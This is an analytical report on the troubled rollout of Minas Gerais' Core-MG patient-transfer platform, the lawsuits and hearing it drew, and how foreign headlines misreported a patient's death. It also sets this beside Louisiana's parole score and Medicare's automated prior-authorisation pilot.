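State prosecutors went to court over the switch from SUSfácil to Core-MG. According to Estado de Minas, they objected that the state had replaced the old platform all at once, that it had obtained the new software without open competition, and that the records in SUSfácil could not be transferred automatically. Patients whose records were not transferred would presumably have dropped out of the queue until someone re-entered them.

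On 22 May, three days after the launch, Judge Wenderson de Souza Lima ordered the state to suspend Core-MG and reactivate SUSfácil everywhere. He held that such an abrupt change violated the principles of efficiency and continuity that govern Brazilian public services. Estado de Minas reported this under a headline about the courts suspending health care "regulated by AI", but the reasons given in its article have little to do with AI and would apply to any badly planned change of software.

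The order lasted about a week at most. *Prefeitura cobra Estado após mudança em sistema de regulação provocar superlotação* (2026) reports that the president of the state's Court of Justice suspended it at the government's request. Core-MG was therefore still running in June. The president saw no concrete proof of a general collapse in care and thought an immediate return to SUSfácil could make transfers even less stable.

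The decision addressed the risk of switching back and left open whether Core-MG was safe. It also let the state benefit from its own haste. If the health department had started with a few regions, as the State Health Council wanted, a judge could have paused the new platform there without disturbing the rest of the state. As of early December 2026, the prosecutors' case does not appear to have reached a final judgment.

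### Juiz de Fora's lawsuit

The city of Juiz de Fora said that on the night of 27 May, ambulances brought far more patients than usual to two of its emergency units, although there had been no major accident. The city blamed Core-MG and said it made no sense to stop treating its own residents and neighbours so that it could treat people from remote towns. The state health department replied that no system failure had disrupted transfers, but did not answer questions about the overcrowding.

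The city sued on 9 June, asking the court to make the state restore orderly transfers and investigate what damage the change had done. Its chief lawyer, Marcus Motta, said the new system was also sending local patients to more distant cities, where their families found it harder to support them. The city does not seem to have said how many people arrived outside the official channel in a normal week under SUSfácil, so we can't tell how many of the 700 it counted were a new problem.

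Smaller towns also objected to where patients were treated. At the end of June, mayors and health secretaries around Passos told Folha da Manhã that their residents waited too long and were going to distant cities even when suitable care was available nearby.

Any change in where patients go will draw complaints from the places that lose out. Patients who get a bed sooner because a city can no longer reserve it for its own residents have no reason to contact the press. Still, the state had promised to treat people close to home whenever a compatible bed was free, and the complaints suggest that it often didn't, or that compatible beds were scarcer than it expected.

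### The hearing on 1 July

State legislator Bella Gonçalves called a public hearing before the legislature's human rights committee. *Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde* (2026), a news report from the morning of the hearing, lists issues people wanted to raise, including vacancies that disappeared from the system and poor links with other software.

Gonçalves said that the state had never presented tests showing that the platform was safe. The health department had said in May that it had tested the model before the launch. Both statements could be true if the department did not share the results.

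The prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes had more specific complaints, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*. She had heard that staff struggled to register patients without identity documents. She also said the platform held inconsistent information about which hospitals could perform which procedures, so it might send a patient to a hospital without the right specialist. Prosecutors also could not see how many patients had died while waiting for a place.

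Prosecutors seem to have had better access before. In SES-MG's *Termo de Cooperação Técnica*, the health department agreed to let them see SUSfácil data on admission and transfer requests. That agreement names the old platform, so it may have become useless when the state switched to the new one. If so, a new agreement would be an easy remedy.

Airton Carlos da Silva, a doctor who once coordinated the old platform, SUSfácil, in the Belo Horizonte area and now regulates admissions for the capital, said regulating doctors had no part in developing the new one, Core-MG, and got too little training. He also said some patients had already gone to hospitals that could not treat them. His knowledge of both systems makes him one of the better witnesses, but having helped run the old one may make him more critical of the new one. A health workers' union asked the state's audit court to examine Core-MG's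 estimated R$23 million cost.

Poliana Cardoso Lopes, speaking for the state, responded that staff could register patients without documents and promised to look into the prosecutors' reports. She pointed to an increase in intensive care beds and other improvements. The news report includes no response from her about the deaths.

### Which complaints concern a machine

| Complaint | Who made it | Main subject |
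|---|---|---|
| The bedside doctor no longer decides how ill a patient is | Molina's family | A machine deciding |
| The score would not rise as test results got worse | Molina's family | A machine deciding |
| The state presented no safety tests | Gonçalves | Missing evidence |
| Prosecutors cannot see deaths among waiting patients | Prosecutors | Missing evidence |
| The platform has wrong information about hospitals | Prosecutors | Faulty data |
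| Old records did not transfer properly | Prosecutors, Juiz de Fora | Data migration |
| The state switched too fast, with too little training | Prosecutors, State Health Council, da Silva | Haste |
| The state bought the software without competition, or paid too much | Prosecutors, health workers' union | Procurement |
| Patients travel too far and some hospitals are overloaded | Juiz de Fora, mayors near Passos | Distance |
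| Gravely ill patients wait too long | Towns near Passos | Shortage of beds, or bad ranking |

Only two of these ten complaints are clearly about a machine's decision, and both come from the same family. The last complaint might also be about one, since a bad ranking would leave gravely ill patients waiting, but so would a shortage of beds.

Even the family's first complaint is partly about an arrangement that predates the software. Under SUSfácil, a regulating doctor elsewhere set the patient's priority, so the bedside doctor did not have the final say then either. Software that rejects a doctor's correction would be new, but no regulating doctor appears to have said publicly that this happened. The lack of such a statement is mild evidence against the family's account, though doctors who work for the state may not feel free to criticise it.

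The state also said in May that more than 200 doctors were analysing cases. Working 24 hours a week each, they would have about nine minutes for each request. That is enough time to examine many files properly, so the software was not necessarily deciding alone. It is unclear whether the doctors used that time to question the software.

Ordinary faults in the platform could be as dangerous as a bad score. A patient whose priority is scored accurately can still die if the platform sends her to a hospital that has no surgeon for her condition.

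### The headlines after Molina's death

Rebeca Molina's death in June brought international attention to a regional dispute. Her family blamed a score that stayed at 6.8, while the state denied that Core-MG had caused the delay. No independent body appears to have established who is right.

Several outlets nevertheless reported the story as fact. The Thai outlet MGR Online reported in *หดหู่!ระบบรพ.บราซิลใช้ปัญญาประดิษฐ์คัดกรองคนไข้* that AI had refused to send the patient to intensive care. The Ukrainian technology site hi-tech.ua published the story under the title *AI prevented admission to intensive care*.

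| Outlet or reporter | Wording | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | "Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed" | Attributes the claim properly, but she died after reaching intensive care |
| Wilkins | The system "forced her to wait five days" | Cites Brazilian television, but treats the cause as known |
| IBTimes UK | "died after being denied an urgent ICU bed" | She got a bed, though late |
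| Tiền Phong | Transfer delayed "because of… AI" (translated) | Gives the state's denial only in the text |
| MGR Online | AI refused to send her to intensive care (translated) | Nobody has shown a refusal |
| hi-tech.ua | "AI prevented admission to intensive care" | She was in intensive care when she died |

People outside the family have confirmed only that the software gives each request a first classification, which doctors then reassess. If the family is right, Core-MG kept Molina waiting by placing her too low in a queue, and other patients took the beds. Readers of the Thai or Ukrainian headline would instead think that a computer had rejected a dying woman's request for a bed.

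Details changed as outlets copied one another. The distance to the hospital was about 300 km in most reports but 500 km in MGR Online's Thai version, which credits RT News. Molina's sister had complained that a tenth of a point could decide who got a bed, because a patient at 6.9 could overtake Molina at 6.8. The Thai version mistakenly gave the other patient's score as 9, so the point of her complaint was lost.

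Most of the articles included the state's reply further down. But "AI" in a headline gave readers in Hanoi and Bangkok a reason to care about a hospital transfer in rural Brazil that "poor data migration" would not have given them.

### Deaths that drew less notice

Patients in Minas Gerais also died while waiting for hospital places under SUSfácil. In October 2022 a woman with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer, went to an emergency unit in Juiz de Fora that could not treat it. Her family went to court, as Molina's later did, and on 30 October a judge gave the state and the city 24 hours to find her a hospital place. She was still waiting when she died in the emergency unit on 6 November.

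In October 2026 the state's Court of Justice upheld the damages awarded to her four children but cut them from R$50,000 to R$35,000 each, according to *Mulher morre esperando leito em UPA de JF e TJMG determina indenização* (2026). The state and the city had blamed a lack of beds and specialists. Judge Maurício Soares replied that shortages and poor management do not cancel a citizen's right to medical help.

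The ruling, which the authorities can still appeal, could matter to Molina's family. The children who won it did not have to show that anyone had ranked their mother wrongly. If other judges follow it, a family may be able to win damages because a bed came too late, regardless of how the software ranked the patient. Their case was stronger in one respect, because the authorities had missed a deadline set by a judge. Reports on Molina mention her family's court action but not the terms of any order.

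Such waits were common enough for court advisers to write about them in general terms. In a technical note on a gravely ill child, the same court's advisory service (TJMG, 2025) regretted that demand exceeded the public health system's capacity and warned that the child could not keep waiting with no date for a place. Minas Gerais spent R$692 million on health litigation in 2025, almost 6% of its health spending (Estado de Minas, *Transição em Minas*, 2026). That sum presumably covers much besides beds, but it shows that many people were already suing over their care before Core-MG existed.

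The death of Brenda Larissa Maia, at about the same time as Molina's, is a closer comparison. Maia, who was also 32, went to an emergency unit near Belo Horizonte on 6 June with chest pains. During the night she filmed empty consulting rooms and posted the video, and soon afterwards she collapsed and died, according to *Mulher morre após denunciar falta de médicos em UPA e gravar vídeo* (Novais, 2026). The city said a full clinical team had been on duty. Police opened an inquiry, and a federal deputy, Nikolas Ferreira, called it shameful for a mayor to abandon a city's health care like this (Sampi's *Mulher grava vídeo sobre falta de médicos e morre em UPA*, 2026).

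People in Minas Gerais were furious about a death even though no AI was involved. They had a video, a named victim and a mayor to blame. The story seems to have stayed mostly in Brazil, and nobody asked whether emergency units should stop using human doctors. When Molina died, by contrast, many reports treated her case as a warning about AI in medicine everywhere.

A third death got even less attention, and there was no score like the 6.8 for foreign reporters to quote. The summary of Zanella (2026), *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação*, a local report on Juiz de Fora's lawsuit, mentions a mother of twins who died while trying to get a neurological intensive care bed. If she was waiting in Core-MG's queue, her death is as relevant to the platform's safety as Molina's.

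### Louisiana

The Louisiana legislature wrote the score's role into law, so the reactions there are about whether the rule is right, not what the score does. Calvin Alexander told ProPublica he felt "betrayed" when the state cancelled his hearing, and compared his position to "walking into a brick wall". His daughter feared he would die before his sentence ended.

Prison reform advocates and civil rights lawyers thought the algorithm was partly a distraction. They called the bill a Trojan horse for killing parole because of the other conditions it added. On that view, a better tool than TIGER would not fix the main problem. Paroles fell steeply among people who did get a hearing, which suggests the critics were at least partly right.

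Pearl Wise, who sat on the board until 2023, objected to the score itself, because prisoners "deserve that opportunity to show they've changed". A Democratic governor appointed Wise and the other former members who publicly criticised the rule, and the law came from a Republican governor, so politics may explain some of the disagreement. But they had also seen the score when deciding these cases, which very few critics of algorithms have done.

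Officials said much less. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said in a statement that Landry's reforms would improve public safety. The board's policy kept all seven members from discussing the use of TIGER to deny parole, and the corrections department declined to be interviewed. We can't tell from their silence whether they agree with the law or doubt it.

### A refusal by Medicare

*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a spinal condition that makes standing painful. His doctors planned a procedure that included a steroid injection, but Medicare refused to cover the injection. They sent more documents and tried twice more. After the third refusal, Magnuson found out that AI had made the decision. "I was outraged," he said. "It's not even another person at the other end?"

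This decision was about payment, so approving Magnuson's injection would not have taken a bed from anyone. His case fell under WISeR, a six-year pilot covering 15 treatments that the government considers overused or prone to fraud. Doctors upload their reasons for a treatment to a website, and a private company's software assesses them. A clinician at the company must review any refusal by the software. On paper, this reverses Louisiana's rule, under which a score can block parole without human review but cannot grant it.

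Magnuson seems to have believed that no person was involved. A clinician may have reviewed his case without anyone telling him, or reviewed it too quickly for it to count as a real review, but Knowles's account doesn't settle this. Doctors also complained that some of the companies struggled to explain their refusals, and that approvals promised within 72 hours could take four weeks or more.

Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval in advance, so some of the anger may be at the new requirement, which would annoy patients even if people did all the checking. But Magnuson also had reason to be outraged at the AI. His doctors had kept sending documents because they thought they were persuading somebody. If no person had read them, that effort was partly wasted, and he had been waiting in pain while nobody considered his doctors' case.

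### What such reactions are evidence of

On one view, reactions like these reveal real defects and express a fair demand to be consulted. People close to a system often notice faults that don't show up in its owner's statistics, and their complaints can get results. Towns near Passos raised their problems together through their regional association before the improvement in communication that they described to Folha da Manhã in August.

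They influenced the campaign for governor too. Estado de Minas' *Gabriel Azevedo propõe plano regional do SUS nos primeiros 100 dias* (2026) reports that in September Gabriel Azevedo, a candidate, promised to track how long the state took to find each patient a destination and how long the transfer then took, and to publish the results in grouped form. Those two figures would be much more informative than the single average the state has published. He lost to Cleitinho Azevedo. At a handover meeting on 23 October, the outgoing governor said the next government would decide which health programmes to keep, so Core-MG's future may be undecided again.

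The demand to be asked is hard to meet patient by patient. A patient in septic shock can't opt out of the queue, and nobody asked patients to consent to SUSfácil either. The public as a whole has to consent before the launch, through legislators and bodies such as the State Health Council. In Minas Gerais, the department did not follow the Council's advice, and the hearing took place six weeks after the whole state had switched. The critics are right about this even if Core-MG turns out to rank patients very well.

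On the other view, the uproar came from the focus on one vivid victim, from hindsight and from the strangeness of a new machine. A rough calculation supports this. SUSfácil handled about 79,000 intensive care requests a year. If 2% of patients at that volume died before a bed came free (an invented figure), there would be about four deaths a day. At that rate, some patient was almost certain to die waiting in the first weeks of Core-MG, whether it was better or worse than the old platform. Her death alone is therefore almost no evidence of which platform is safer.

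Hindsight also makes the score look worse. People now know that Molina was dying, but on 2 June her doctors thought she had gallstones. A score of 6.8 might have been sensible that day but indefensible four days later, and the reports do not make clear when she had it. They also don't name or picture the patients who supposedly went ahead of her with scores of 8, one of whom might have died instead if the software had put her first.

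This view explains why a complaint gets attention, but the complaint may still be true. Molina's sister claimed that the software would not accept a higher score as the test results got worse. If investigators confirmed this, it would be a serious defect no matter how many people had died under SUSfácil. The quieter response to earlier deaths is also a weak defence of the software. The judges who awarded damages for the 2022 death evidently did not think it was acceptable, and perhaps the public should have been angrier then.

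Unfamiliarity is a reason for caution as well as a source of prejudice. After 20 years of SUSfácil, one more failure would barely change anyone's estimate of how often it failed. Core-MG had been running for only two weeks when Molina fell ill, so an early sign of trouble should change our estimate of its failure rate more.

How much a public reaction should count depends on what people want it to achieve. One credible complaint justifies reviewing a patient's records, because a review takes little effort and the same fault may affect others. Shutting down a platform requires stronger evidence, since patients could also die during a rushed return to the old one. A government would first need to compare deaths and delays under both systems.

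Objections of principle should count for more when the people making them know what the system does. Louisiana's prisoners and former board members know, and they object to a rule that anyone can read in the statute. A reader who has read only that an AI refused a dying woman a bed is objecting to something nobody has shown happened. The state could correct that impression by publishing, with her family's permission, what the software did with her file.
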